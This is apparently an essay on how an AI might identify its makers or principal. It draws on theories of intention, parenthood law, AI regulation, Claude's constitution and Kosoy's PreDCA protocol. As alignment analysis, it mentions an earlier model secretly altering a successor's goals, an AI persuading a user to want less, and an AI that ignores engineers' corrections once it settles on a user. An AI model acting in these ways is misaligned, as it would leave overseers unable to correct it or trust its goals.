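An AI can't observe its makers' intentions, so it needs a test based on evidence of what they wanted and believed. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) provides one. Its definition of intention, like its definition of degree of blame, uses the probabilities an agent assigns to different situations, but it also uses a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to act if that outcome had already been settled.

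In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it could make no difference to Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it could make no difference to Sibella, so he intends to kill only Rufus. If Louis wants both of them dead, the simple test fails because each death alone is reason enough to plant the bomb, so the full definition considers outcomes together.

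Let a be the act, and let REF(a) be the reference set, the alternatives we compare it with. The agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a if some set O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

- If the variables in O′ took the values that a would give them anyway, some act in REF(a) would be at least as good as a.
- No smaller part of O′ has this property.

We can apply this to an engineer in the running example. Suppose the engineer values the AI's existence at 8 units and the salary at 3, and the effort costs 2. The engineer gives each of the four colleagues an even chance of working, and is sure that everyone else will contribute. The AI then exists with probability 11/16 if the engineer works and 5/16 if not. Working is worth 8 × 11/16 + 3 − 2 = 6.5 units. The only alternative is to stay at home, and its value depends on what the engineer would get regardless:

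| What the engineer gets regardless | Value of staying at home |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 |
| The salary | 5.5 |
| The 11/16 chance of the AI | 5.5 |
| Both | 8.5 |

Only the last figure is at least 6.5, so the smallest set that removes the reason to work contains both the AI and the salary. The engineer intends to affect both.

A second engineer has the same salary and beliefs but values the AI at only 4 units. For this engineer, working is worth 3.75 units, and staying at home with the salary is worth 4.25. This engineer would therefore stay at home if the salary were guaranteed, so the salary is all the engineer intends to affect by working. By this test, only the first engineer intended to make the AI, although both may have written the same code.

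Spare engineers are a problem for this criterion, as they are for the but-for criterion. If the first engineer is certain that all four colleagues will work, the AI will exist whether or not the engineer goes to work, so creating it is no reason to go. The engineer then intends to affect only the salary, and so doesn't count as a builder.

We can partly repair this by adding a variable for the engineer's own code and making the salary depend on it. Both engineers would stay at home if their code appeared by itself, so both intend to produce the code. A criterion could count everyone who intentionally made a part of the AI, but it would also count the author of a free software library who never heard of the project, unless we require that people made their part for this AI.

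The choice of reference set also matters. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who cares equally about schools and clinics. He chooses a program that would support five schools and four clinics over one that would support two schools and five clinics. If we compare his choice with every alternative, the definition implies that he intends to support only the schools, because he would switch to the second program if five schools were guaranteed support anyway. If we compare it only with doing nothing, he intends to support both. The comparison with doing nothing is more sensible here, but an AI examining a lead who chose between two projects would need to know which comparison to make.

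The same paper contains a useful idea for excluding bystanders. Blame compares an act with everything else the person could have done. By that measure, a man who doesn't shoot his neighbor is fully responsible for the neighbor's survival. Praise, the authors suggest, should compare an act only with a default, usually doing nothing, and should require that the person intended the outcome. A stranger who leaves a data center alone has only done the default, and so deserves no credit for the AI. At least in this respect, identifying an AI's builders is more like assigning praise than assigning blame.

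### Typing errors and flipped bits

One can also sort the causes of an AI's properties by intention. Yudkowsky asks what an AI should do if it plans to type "friendly" and an unplanned cause puts a "q" after the "fr". Unless it has a specific reason to think "frqendly" is better, it should delete the letter and carry on with the plan. He calls the source of such an error an extraneous cause. A programmer's typo, a buggy line of code and a bit flipped by radiation are all extraneous causes that shape an AI without giving it a reason to keep the result.

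This distinction corrects mistakes in earlier criteria. A flipped bit could greatly influence the AI's behavior, and the clerk who typed an extra zero on the chip order counted as a cause because the error was abnormal. Neither carries out anyone's plan, so neither has any authority over the AI.

The distinction is based on a rule Yudkowsky calls derivative validity, under which nothing can be more valid than its cause. He wants the rule to stop an AI from concluding that its makers were fundamentally wrong and that it should find a purpose without them. If the human thinking that produced the AI is worthless, so are the goals the AI got from it. An AI that turned to another source of goals would have to explain where that source gets its validity.

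Under the rule, an invalid cause cannot have a valid effect. Yudkowsky concedes that the rule is flawed because it has no starting point. There were no valid causes soon after the Big Bang, and there are some now, so an invalid cause must at some point have had a valid effect. He replies that a rule that invalidates everything also invalidates itself and the reason for applying it. He considers either accepting that invalid causes once had valid effects or using the rule only to correct clearly identifiable errors, and admits to being "still slightly shaky on this part".

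The regress is also a problem for an AI looking for its builders. Under this rule, the programmers can't have more authority than the teachers and parents who shaped their ideas, so tracing authority back to its source leads away from the builders. The rule gives no reason to stop at the first person who planned this AI.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI's goals to rest ultimately on features that humans share, not on the personalities of the programmers who happened to write it. In a 2002 mailing list message, he imagines a programmer and an AI discussing what to do if greater intelligence made every human selfish. The programmer tells the AI that its roots should then extend back beyond the people who built it, and that it should at minimum respect all six billion living humans equally. An AI can learn which parts of itself are mistakes by identifying extraneous causes, but Yudkowsky's use of the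 idea doesn't make the AI's builders its principal.

### The problem of too many parents

Philosophers have discussed a similar question about children for decades. Some hold that people have parental duties to a child because they caused it to exist. Henry Sidgwick, quoted in *Does egg donation for mitochondrial replacement techniques generate parental responsibilities?*, reasoned that a parent who brings a helpless child into the world and then neglects it indirectly causes its suffering.

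One objection is that many people besides the parents cause a child to exist. The child might never have been born without a fertility doctor, a friend who introduced the couple, or the couple's own parents, who kept asking for grandchildren. In *A lost cause?* (2020), Teresa Baron calls this the problem of "too many parents".

One defense appeals to closeness. James Lindemann Nelson argues that providing the egg or sperm is highly proximate to conception and, together with the other parent's contribution, sufficient for it. Baron replies that this is false for a couple who use in vitro fertilization (IVF), because conception doesn't happen until a clinician brings the egg and sperm together. The operator who starts an AI's final training run is in the same position as the clinician, so a rule based on closeness has trouble excluding either of them.

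Baron sets three requirements for a causal account. It must identify at least one person who has parental duties, limit those duties to a few people on non-arbitrary grounds, and avoid imposing heavy burdens on people such as the clinician. She argues that a purely causal account can't meet all three. If it excludes the clinician because only the couple intended to raise the child, then intention determines who has parental duties, and the account is no longer causal.

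Other writers base parenthood on intention. Hill argued in 1991 that the people who first planned to have a child have a stronger claim to be its parents than anyone whose claim rests on a biological tie or on having carried it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* gives the example of the Khans, a couple who choose an egg provider, a sperm provider and a woman to carry the child. On Hill's view the Khans are the only parents, because they "carefully and intentionally orchestrated the procreational act".

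The Supreme Court of California adopted a version of this test in *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993). Anna Johnson had agreed to carry a couple's child for $10,000 and then tried to keep the baby. The court ruled six to one that the natural mother was "she who intended to procreate the child" and raise it as her own (Los Angeles Times, 1993). Justice Kennard dissented because she thought the child's best interests should come first.

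The court used intention to choose between two women who had each performed part of a mother's biological role. The test would have been much less useful if it had required the court to search the child's whole past for people who wanted the child to be born, since the grandparents may have wanted that too.

Later decisions differed on who counts as a parent. In *John A. v. Buzzanca*, a California court held that a husband and wife were the lawful parents of a child biologically related to neither of them, because they had initiated and consented to the procedure that produced the child. But in *K.M. v. E.G.*, the state's supreme court found that both the woman who gave birth to twins and the woman who provided the eggs were their mothers. In a dissent, Werdegar agreed that a child can have two mothers, and read the earlier rule of one natural mother as applying only to cases like Johnson's.

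### What carries over to AI

The two problems have a similar structure. The ancestor corresponds to the grandparents and the operator to the clinician, and Baron's demand for non-arbitrary limits is the same as the fourth test for a criterion. In both problems, the search for a better definition of cause has ended with writers appealing to something other than causation.

Mixing causation and intention is less of a problem for the designers of an AI than for the philosophers Baron criticizes. A causal theory of parenthood has to explain why causing a child to exist creates a duty. A designer only needs a description that picks out the right people, so a mixture is acceptable if it does that.

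Only a few people can share parental duties, since a child needs close relationships. An AI could serve thousands of people at once, so a long list of builders isn't necessarily a mistake. Some people also want to avoid being counted as parents because of the obligations, whereas being counted as a builder would bring control over an AI. People would therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much they had intended to make the AI, and to write emails as evidence of that intention.

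In *Why and How to Prefer a Causal Account of Parenthood*, Porter (2014) suggests separating two roles that the word "parent" combines. A "maker" causes a child to exist, and a "parent" takes on the job of raising it. Makers must ensure that the child is cared for, and must generally become its parents if nobody else will. Makers may include egg and sperm donors and perhaps IVF technicians. Baron objects that this still gives the technicians too heavy a duty.

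For an AI, there is more reason to separate the people who made it from the people it should serve, because they could be different groups. Designers who used "the people who built you" to identify the principal would be assuming that they are the same. An adopted child, similarly, has no trouble understanding that the people who made them are not the people raising them.

### Investors, ministers and workers kept in the dark

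Intention without involvement in the work is too broad a test for who created an AI. An investor who wants a return usually intends the AI to exist, because the return depends on it. A minister who funds a national AI project may want it more than any of the engineers do. Millions of people may hope that somebody builds a certain kind of AI, though their hopes have little effect on whether it gets built.

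Hilpinen requires that an author's own work connect the intention to the object, which excludes investors and ministers who only provide money. Many project leads don't write code either, but they set the goals, choose the staff and reject work that doesn't fit the plan. A minister who requires the AI to speak a national language and teach the official version of history does some of this too. In ordinary speech, we readily credit such people with making the result. For example, we say that the pharaoh Khufu built the Great Pyramid, though he presumably did none of the physical work.

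Secrecy causes the opposite error. During the Second World War, thousands of people worked at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium for the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Many were young women who watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles in the right range. Their managers did not tell them what the machines were for, and most did not learn that they had been helping to make a bomb until the news came out in August 1945. In a wartime contest, the women produced more than a crew of scientists who understood the machines.

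The Oak Ridge workers intended to keep the needles in range, but they could not have intended to build a bomb they didn't know about. A test that requires intention to make the final product therefore excludes them, just as the test based on degree of blame excluded the engineer who believed the code was for a spam filter. Excluding them might be right if we are asking who designed the bomb, but it seems wrong if we are asking who helped to build it.

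Some of the people who label data for AI companies are in a similar position. They sort images, rate answers or write examples that a model learns from. In 2023 the journalist Josh Dzieza described workers for Remotasks, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. Their projects had code names, and they often didn't know which company the work was for or what it would train. Their ratings can affect how a model behaves, so some of them might rank higher on influence than an engineer who maintains the servers.

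We could include such workers by counting as a builder anyone who did work that the plan for the AI called for, whether or not they knew what the work was for. The Oak Ridge workers and the labelers would then count, and the farmer would not. But the plan also called for chips and electricity, so the staff of the chip plant and the power company would count too, unless the AI looked only at people the project had hired to work on the AI itself. That distinction depends on contracts and job descriptions, which are rules people have made about who does what.

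### Roles that laws assign

Laws about AI usually define a role and give its duties or rights to whoever meets the definition. They rarely require working out who caused a system.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A company that commissions a model can therefore be its provider without writing any of its code. The engineers who write the code usually aren't providers, because they don't market the model under their own names.

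A company can also become a provider by modifying someone else's model. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that set an indicative threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A company whose modification uses more than that becomes a provider, but its duties cover only the modification. The guidelines give the Commission's reading of the Act, but don't bind the courts.

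California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The definition also covers developers who intend to use that much. A very literal reading of "initiated the training" could include the technician who pressed start, though the law's duties are clearly meant for companies. Under this definition, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations has no frontier developer, even if it is obvious who made it.

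British copyright law uses a broader description for computer-generated works. When a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work has no human author, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats as the author the person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government asked whether to keep or remove this protection. The law counts computer programs as literary works, so the provision could apply to code that one AI writes for another.

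In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, an English court considered whether the player of a pool video game was the author of the images on the screen. It decided that the person who designed the game and wrote its program had made the necessary arrangements, and that the player had only played the game. By the same reasoning, an operator who starts a training run has not made the arrangements for the AI. But "arrangements" could also include raising money and hiring staff, and the Act uses the same phrase to define a film's producer. An investor who organized the whole project might have a better claim than an engineer who wrote a tenth of the code.

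| Rule | Who fills the role | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | provider | developing or commissioning the model, and marketing it under one's own name |
| 2025 guidelines | modifier who becomes a provider | more than a third of the original computing power |
| California's SB 53 | frontier developer | training or starting to train a model above 10²⁶ operations |
| UK copyright law | author of a computer-generated work | making the necessary arrangements |

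A single AI could have a different maker under each of these rules. That is no contradiction, because the laws have different purposes.

### How Claude's constitution names a principal

AI companies can also assign roles. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They are Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build products with Claude) and users. The constitution describes Anthropic as the company that trains and deploys Claude and is ultimately responsible for it. It says Claude should generally trust Anthropic more than operators or users, but should not obey it in everything and should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

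When the principals disagree about safety, the constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say. It attributes this to current laws and norms, which make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and explicitly not to any special virtue or wisdom of the company. Claude doesn't have to reconstruct its history to find out whom to listen to, because it has been given the company's name and a description of its role, both supported by law outside the company.

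This approach excludes ancestors, bystanders and the chip plant. It also excludes the engineers as individuals. They can influence Claude through the company's processes, but even an engineer who typed much of the code has no personal authority over it. Whether excluding them is a mistake depends on who counts as a builder. People asked who made Claude will often name the company, and in that sense the approach gives the right answer. If the question is about the people who built Claude, the constitution doesn't answer it, because it addresses who may speak for the company instead.

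### Whether a stipulated line is arbitrary

A legal threshold can serve a purpose even if its exact position is arbitrary. Elections need a voting age that everyone can check in advance, and an age near adulthood works better than 8 or 48, even though nothing special happens on a person's eighteenth birthday. The Commission's one-third rule can be defended similarly. Companies need to know before they modify a model whether the duties will apply to them, and a company just above the threshold has to document only its own changes.

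The defense is weaker if we use the same threshold to choose an AI's principal. A company that used 34 percent of the original computing power would gain a say over the AI, but one that used 32 percent would not. Computing power is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because a small amount of extra training can change an AI's goals, while a large amount can improve its abilities without changing its goals. Two companies that each added a fifth of the original computing power could together transform the AI without either becoming a provider.

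Marketing a product under one's own name is also a good basis for liability. Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, a company that puts its name on a system already on the market generally takes over the provider's duties. This protects customers, who can complain to the company on the label. But the name on the label is a bad basis for an AI's loyalty, because the AI would change principals whenever somebody changed the name.

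If the aim is to have a known organization that can correct an AI and be held to account by others, Anthropic's choice of the legally responsible company is reasonable and fits that aim better than a causal threshold does. It also doesn't depend on a numerical cutoff. The choice is still a stipulation, and someone who thinks AI should serve the public has grounds to reject it. But Anthropic stipulates openly, whereas a designer who presents a five percent threshold as a discovery about causation obscures the same kind of choice.

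### When the company is sold, split or captured

A role can pass to people who had nothing to do with making the AI. If a rival buys the company, the buyer will usually take over its duties, its computers and its control of the model. The engineers' intention to make the AI doesn't pass to the buyer. For oversight, deferring to whoever holds the role is sensible, since the former engineers may no longer have access to the systems needed to correct the AI. But if the AI is supposed to carry out its makers' wishes, deferring to the new role holder would mean carrying out the wishes of someone who didn't make it.

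Staff can also leave a company that hasn't been sold. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and several people who had led the work, including Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's first author, left and helped found Anthropic. A rule based on roles would still connect GPT-3 with OpenAI, while a rule based on intention and work would include some leaders of a competitor among its creators.

If the company splits in two, both successors may keep some of the staff and a copy of the model. A law can treat each as a provider of what it sells. An AI told to follow "the company" would need a rule, written before the split, for which successor to follow. A court could eventually decide, but the AI might have to act before the ruling.

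Capture is more dangerous because the formal role may not change. A faction could take control of a company's training systems, or a thief could copy the weights and issue instructions in the company's name. Under Claude's constitution, if Claude has strong evidence that its weights have been stolen, or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorization, it should withdraw its help and become safely passive. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct.

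If Claude is stolen, the constitution does not tell it to look for its true makers and serve them. A theft doesn't change who wrote the code, so a description based on history would still refer to the same people. But the AI would have to decide for itself who they were when the people who usually oversee it could not check its answer. A mistake could put it under the control of the wrong people, whereas a passive AI at least gives the thief no help.

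## PreDCA, a protocol in which the AI looks for its makers

In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI agents, proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a protocol in which an AI looks for its makers. The AI works out who could have stopped it from existing, chooses which of them to serve, infers what they want, and acts on that. The first two steps use a but-for test, a rule about closeness and a measure of information, so they show how well these criteria work when someone tries to turn them into a procedure.

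### A universe seen from outside

PreDCA needs an AI that reasons using infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. The protocol uses a little of both infra-Bayesianism and physicalism.

An ordinary Bayesian AI spreads its belief over a list of hypotheses and assumes that one of them is true. An AI that is itself part of the universe can't safely assume this, because a complete description of the universe won't fit inside it. As Kosoy explained in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for cases where the true environment may not be on the list. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave a question open without putting a probability on each answer. Formally it is a set of probability distributions, and the AI chooses the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best. (A policy is a complete rule for what to do after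 every possible series of observations.)

Most formal models of an AI describe the world through the AI's own inputs and outputs. A physicalist hypothesis describes the whole universe, including the AI, and covers both what the physical world is like and what every program would output. The AI can use both to work out which programs the universe is running. The universe is running a program if and only if something physical would differ if the program's output were different. For example, a robot might move left if the output were 0 and right if it were 1. To apply this test, the AI has to leave the output open at first, since it can't consider what would follow from a different answer to 2 + 2 if it has already ruled out every answer but 4.

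On this view people are programs too, and the AI finds them in the same way. It then has to recognize which programs are agents. Kosoy scores a program by how well its behavior serves some goal U:

g = −log₂ Pr[a random policy serves U at least as well as the program does]

From this the AI subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest description of the goal. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, shows why with a shopper, Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. Suppose one random policy in 1,024 would collect red things as well as she did, so g is 10, and "pick red things" takes 6 bits to describe. That goal scores 10 − 6 = 4. The goal "pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" fits her behavior more closely. If only one random policy in about a million does as well at it, g is 20, but with a description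 of 30 bits it scores −10. The AI concludes that Alice likes red because that goal has the higher score.

If this works, it removes a difficulty with every causal model in the earlier sections, whose verdicts depended on the modeler's choice of variables. Here the mathematics determines the list of agents. The AI still needs a threshold for how high a program must score to count as an agent, and the length of a description still depends on the choice of language. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes a later version of the score that barely depends on the language.

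### Anyone who could have stopped it

For detection, PreDCA defines an agent H as a precursor of the AI if H could have followed some policy under which the AI's program would not have run.

This is the but-for test applied to whole policies. In the running example, each variable has two values, so the engineer either works or doesn't. In Kosoy's definition, the variable has a value for every policy the engineer could have followed, and the test is met if at least one of those policies would have prevented the AI from existing.

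Suppose each engineer can work, stay at home, or sabotage the project. The AI now exists if the old conditions hold and nobody sabotages anything. The other four engineers can finish the job if one stays at home, but there is no AI if one deletes the code and the backups. All five therefore pass the but-for test without Halpern and Pearl's repair, and each one's degree of responsibility rises from 1/3 to 1, the same as the ancestor's and the lead's. The definition also includes people whom other criteria excluded, such as the junior engineer whose 60 units of work turned out to be unnecessary and the one who thought the code was for a spam filter.

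But it includes them because of the damage they could have done, regardless of what they contributed. An engineer who wrote half the code qualifies on the same grounds as a stranger with a can of gasoline. According to Soto, the person who pressed the start button is a precursor, and perhaps so are that person's cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable, and distant aliens, who could have invaded long ago.

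The definition includes even people who are not ancestors of anyone alive. A Bronze Age farmer with no living descendants is a precursor if he could have killed someone who does have them. He need not have known what the killing would prevent, because a policy counts even if it works by luck. For the same reason, a visitor who walked past an unlocked terminal is a precursor if typing some string of characters would have erased the AI.

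The definition also inherits the problem of how finely to describe the effect. If the effect is that this exact program runs, then a colleague who could have talked the engineers into a slightly different learning rule could have prevented it, even though the lab would have ended up with nearly the same AI. Because the definition is yes-or-no, it is also hard to apply to uncertain histories. Kosoy sets aside cases such as an agent who exists only with some probability. A policy that would only have made the AI less likely raises the same difficulty, and any rule for how much less likely is enough would be a cutoff.

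Detection excludes anything that isn't an agent, such as the asteroid, and anything that exists because of the AI's own choices. Kosoy kept this step even after adding a far narrower rule, because without it the AI could create a new agent with convenient wishes and serve that agent.

### When the history is already settled

The definition fails if a hypothesis already specifies what H did. In a structural causal model, an intervention can set L to 0 even when everything in the model makes it 1. With Kosoy's usual counterfactuals, the AI instead supposes that the lead followed a certain policy by ruling out every history in which the lead did something else. If the hypothesis makes the lead's approval certain, supposing a refusal rules out every history, leaving none in which to check whether the AI runs. The AI would then fail to detect the lead, and it would miss more of its makers as it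 learned more about its past.

Kosoy gives several reasons why this may matter little:

- A hypothesis that settles exactly what the lead did may take so much longer to describe that the AI gives it almost no weight.
- A hypothesis that leaves the decision completely open has the opposite trouble. Its worst case is that the AI never runs at all, and nothing the AI plans can improve on that, so the hypothesis hardly affects its decisions.
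- The lead may have approved only because tests predicted how the AI would behave. The AI's existence then depends on its own policy, which is a case the framework can handle, and detection works.

The second of these mainly gives a reason to hope for the third. Kosoy therefore also proposes a repair, in which the AI considers coarser versions of the hypothesis that leave open something the original settled. For example, "the lead approved the project" becomes "the lead made a decision about the project", so the lead can refuse, which would prevent the AI from existing. At first Kosoy suggested using only coarsenings that are not much more complex to describe than the original. A neater version weights all coarsenings by simplicity, applies the supposition to the whole collection, and rescales what is left. She calls the results soft counterfactuals.

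Under a vague enough hypothesis, almost anybody could have stopped the project, so the repair could count people as precursors even if they never had the power to interfere. This would do little harm, since almost everybody is already a precursor.

### Sorting the crowd

In the second step, classification, Kosoy sorts precursors into three classes. Humans are benign. Animals (including the cat), earlier AI systems and other non-human agents in the AI's ordinary history are irrelevant. The malign class exists because the AI may suspect that it is in a simulation run by someone who wants to control it. If a hypothesis contains a malign precursor, the AI discards the whole hypothesis.

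The irrelevant class settles by stipulation whether an earlier model can have standing, a question the courts' rules left open. Even if an earlier model wrote all of its successor's code, or secretly altered the successor's goals for its own reasons, it would have no standing under PreDCA because it isn't human.

Aliens are harder to classify. In Kosoy's outline of the protocol, the AI discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. If real aliens could have invaded, they would count as such a precursor, and the AI would discard the true hypothesis about its own past. In her fuller description, the AI avoids this by treating these aliens as irrelevant, but the classifier then has to distinguish a harmless alien from a hostile one running a simulation.

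Kosoy mentions that a classifier could draw on the agency score, estimates of how much computation an agent uses, a rough model of humans from neuroscience, and whatever the designers know about other AIs. She admits she has no concrete plan for making a good enough classifier, because it would need contributions from outside computer science.

Even a perfect classifier would not single out the builders, because it would leave every human who could have stopped the AI as a candidate. That means nearly every human who has lived and, as Kosoy says, perhaps some hominids. An AI that narrowed the candidates no further would serve humanity as a whole, including people who have died.

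### Timing a round trip

Kosoy's narrower rule is for identifying the user, her term for a specific person whom the AI should assist. It relies on mutual information, which earlier measured how far an engineer's choice of objective determined the kind of AI. Here it measures how much two agents can learn about each other's actions once the AI is running.

Suppose that the AI acts at random just after it starts. The more another agent's observations reveal about those actions, the more strongly the AI has affected that agent. The moments in other agents' lives that the AI can affect make up its future causal cone. Next, suppose that the other agent acts at random, and measure how much this affects what the AI observes up to some time t. The moments at which agents can affect those observations make up a past causal cone. An agent in both cones has seen something the AI did and has been able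 to respond by time t. As t grows from near zero, the first precursor to appear in both cones is, to a first approximation, the user.

In effect the AI times a round trip. Here are some invented but plausible times for the running example, with a few additions:

| Agent | How the agent follows the AI | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring program | reads every output | 0.01 seconds |
| Operator | watches the screen | 2 seconds |
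| Engineer | checks the logs | 20 minutes |
| Project lead | gets a daily report | 1 day |
| Investor | gets a quarterly report | 3 months |
| Aliens in the Centauri system | watch Earth's radio signals | over 8 years |
| Engineer who died before the launch | cannot | never |
| Ancestor | cannot | never |

We don't need a cutoff to exclude the ancestor, who is dead and can't read a screen. Adding a server or a manager between two people changed the ranking when we counted steps, but now it does so only if it slows the message down.

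Kosoy then refines the rule, since speed is only part of what makes someone a user. The user probably sees every character the AI displays, but the AI's sensors can't pick up every nerve signal in the user's brain, so information flow is unequal in the two directions. She suggests setting t so that only the user should have completed the trip by then, and having the AI select the agent that does so with the highest mutual information. Suppose the AI prints one of 1,024 strings at random. An operator who reads it receives 10 bits, while an engineer whose log records only whether the run crashed receives at most 1.

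The value of t is a cutoff, but it is easier to defend than a ten-year limit on contributions because the designers can set it by checking who is in the room.

The rule still needs the classifier. The monitoring program comes first in the table by a wide margin, and if it scores highly enough to count as an agent, it is ruled out only because it isn't human. A cat that swats at the moving cursor could also finish its round trip before the operator has read the first word.

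### The person at the keyboard

The nearest human in the table is the operator, the same technician whom the last-actor rule picked out. This rule measures only what passes between people and the AI after it starts, so the engineers' work beforehand doesn't affect the result, even if they spent three years on it. The engineer who chose the training objective gets no credit for the 3 bits of influence they had over what kind of AI it would be. An engineer who died a week before the launch is excluded as completely as the ancestor, for the same reason.

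Kosoy doesn't claim otherwise. Her target is the user, and a lone researcher who builds an AI and switches it on is both user and builder. In a company, the user and the builder are different people unless the designers arrange for the right person to be at the screen. This may be sensible, because it connects the AI to a person without names or photographs, and a rival can't change that connection afterwards by editing a file. But the designers have then chosen the principal by deciding who sits at the screen, so anyone who controls access to it on the first day controls the AI.

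The rule works poorly for a large team. Suppose Google had wanted Gemini 2.5 to serve its 3,295 listed authors. No value of t would separate them from the public. An author who tested the model on the first morning would complete a round trip in seconds, while one who kept the machines running might never read an output. By the time the slowest author had completed a round trip, journalists and many customers would have too.

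Kosoy later changed the rule so that every agent inside the threshold counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't have exactly one user. This protects the AI against confusing cases, but it would also make the AI discard the true hypothesis if two engineers sat side by side at the launch.

### Serving people as they were

In the third step, assistance, the AI infers and combines the wishes of those it has found, who in the original version were all the human precursors. The AI aggregates their utility functions within each hypothesis, then puts the results from different hypotheses on a common scale and adds them up. Kosoy also considers letting the hypotheses vote on the AI's policy, weighted by their prior probabilities, using a maximal lottery. This method chooses a random mixture of options that no other mixture would be expected to beat in a head-to-head vote.

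The 2023 version adds bargaining between the people who might be the user. If d is the policy the AI would otherwise have followed, the AI picks the policy π that makes this product as large as possible:

(U₁(π) − U₁(d)) × (U₂(π) − U₂(d)) × …

The product has one factor for each possible user, and no factor may be negative. A policy that gains one possible user 9 units and another 1 has a product of 9. A policy that gains each of them 4 has a product of 16, so the AI prefers it, although the total gain is smaller.

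The AI counts only what these people were like before it started. An AI that served its user's current wishes could make its task easier by changing those wishes, for example by persuading the user to want very little. PreDCA instead relies on the program the person was already running when the AI was switched on, and nothing the AI does later can change what that program was. Because the AI uses the whole program, and not just a record of past actions, it can also consider what the person would have done in situations that never came up. Soto points out that the AI also has no channel through which people send it rewards or corrections, so it can't tamper with one.

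The drawback is that if a user changes their mind after the launch, the AI need not respect the change, except so far as the user's earlier self wanted it to. Kosoy herself lists a related weakness, which is that once the AI is confident it has found its precursors, it defers to people only as much as the precursors' inferred wishes require. If it had settled on the technician, it would have no reason of its own to listen to the engineers' protests. She hopes that better tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning would reduce the danger. She also doubts that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, is a good foundation to build on, since she finds the concept unnatural and hard to formalize. I think corrigibility matters more here than in most alignment proposals, because an AI that identifies its own principal could also get that wrong, and people would normally fix such an error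 by correcting the AI from outside.

### Soto's critique and Kosoy's answers

Soto followed the summary of PreDCA with a critique, and Kosoy answered much of it in the comments.

One objection is that the test for which programs the universe is running can also pick out programs it isn't running. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a set of axioms, another searches for a proof that there is none, and exactly one of them will succeed. Even if the universe runs only the first, a different output from the second would imply a different output from the first, so both programs pass the test. The test therefore detects which programs' outputs the universe contains information about.

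Soto illustrated the point with an example. One program simulates a computer that searches for a contradiction in a set of axioms and gives a person an electric shock if it finds one. The program reports only whether the person screamed. A second program searches for a model of the same axioms and involves no person. Each result determines the other, so Soto asked whether the AI would see a person in both cases. Kosoy replied that it would not, because a real person, or a full simulation of one, involves many more computations than the final scream, including everything the person does along the way, and the second program holds no information about those. By the same reasoning, an AI that read an engineer's personnel file would not mistake the file for the engineer. Kosoy's reply answers the example but does not change the test.

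Another objection was that the framework could not represent ordinary human values. In the original theory, a universe that ran more computations could never be worse than one that ran fewer, a condition known as monotonicity. The destruction of the universe was therefore always the worst possible outcome, as was death for an agent that cared only about its own experiences. Many people think that some lives are worse than no life, but an AI could not have acted on that belief even if it had correctly identified its builders. Kosoy conceded that any answer she could give involved accepting something strange.

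In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published a version without the condition. The earlier mathematics always left open the possibility that the universe was running every computation, so a hypothesis could never rule any of them out. Ogren's version keeps the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the physical facts allow, together with what those imply. A hypothesis can now rule out a certain experience, and the AI can count the absence of that experience as good. This fixes the assistance step but doesn't change who counts as a precursor.

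Soto also doubted that a rough model of human thinking could reliably pick out humans when the AI must search so many hypotheses, some containing agents made to look human. Kosoy replied that she no longer thought such a model necessary, because the threshold for users, with its rule about discarding hypotheses, would do most of the filtering. Soto then asked whether a simulator could arrange a faster round trip than the real user's. She answered that a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including its exchanges with the user, so the user would stay inside the threshold. The AI would then find two users and discard the hypothesis. She did see a problem if the simulation contained only a crude copy of the user that didn't register as an agent. She hopes to turn these arguments into a theorem, much as cryptographers prove that a protocol resists every attack of a given kind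 without listing the attacks.

They disagreed most clearly about lock-in. Soto worried that PreDCA would fix the quirks of its users, or of their civilization, into the future along with their values. Kosoy didn't think this was a meaningful concern. If the users want humanity to keep developing its values, the AI will help it do so, and if they don't, she sees no separate standard by which they should want it. Her position is coherent, but it makes it very important which people the AI identifies as its users. An AI that mistook the operator for the builders would preserve whatever the operator wanted for humanity.

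### From PreDCA to superimitation

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation, and a later edit to the article calls it Computational Superimitation. Superimitation means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals much better. In this shorter version of the protocol, the AI identifies all the agents in each hypothesis and looks for the user among them. It discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one; otherwise, it infers the user's utility function. It then chooses the policy that does best across the remaining hypotheses.

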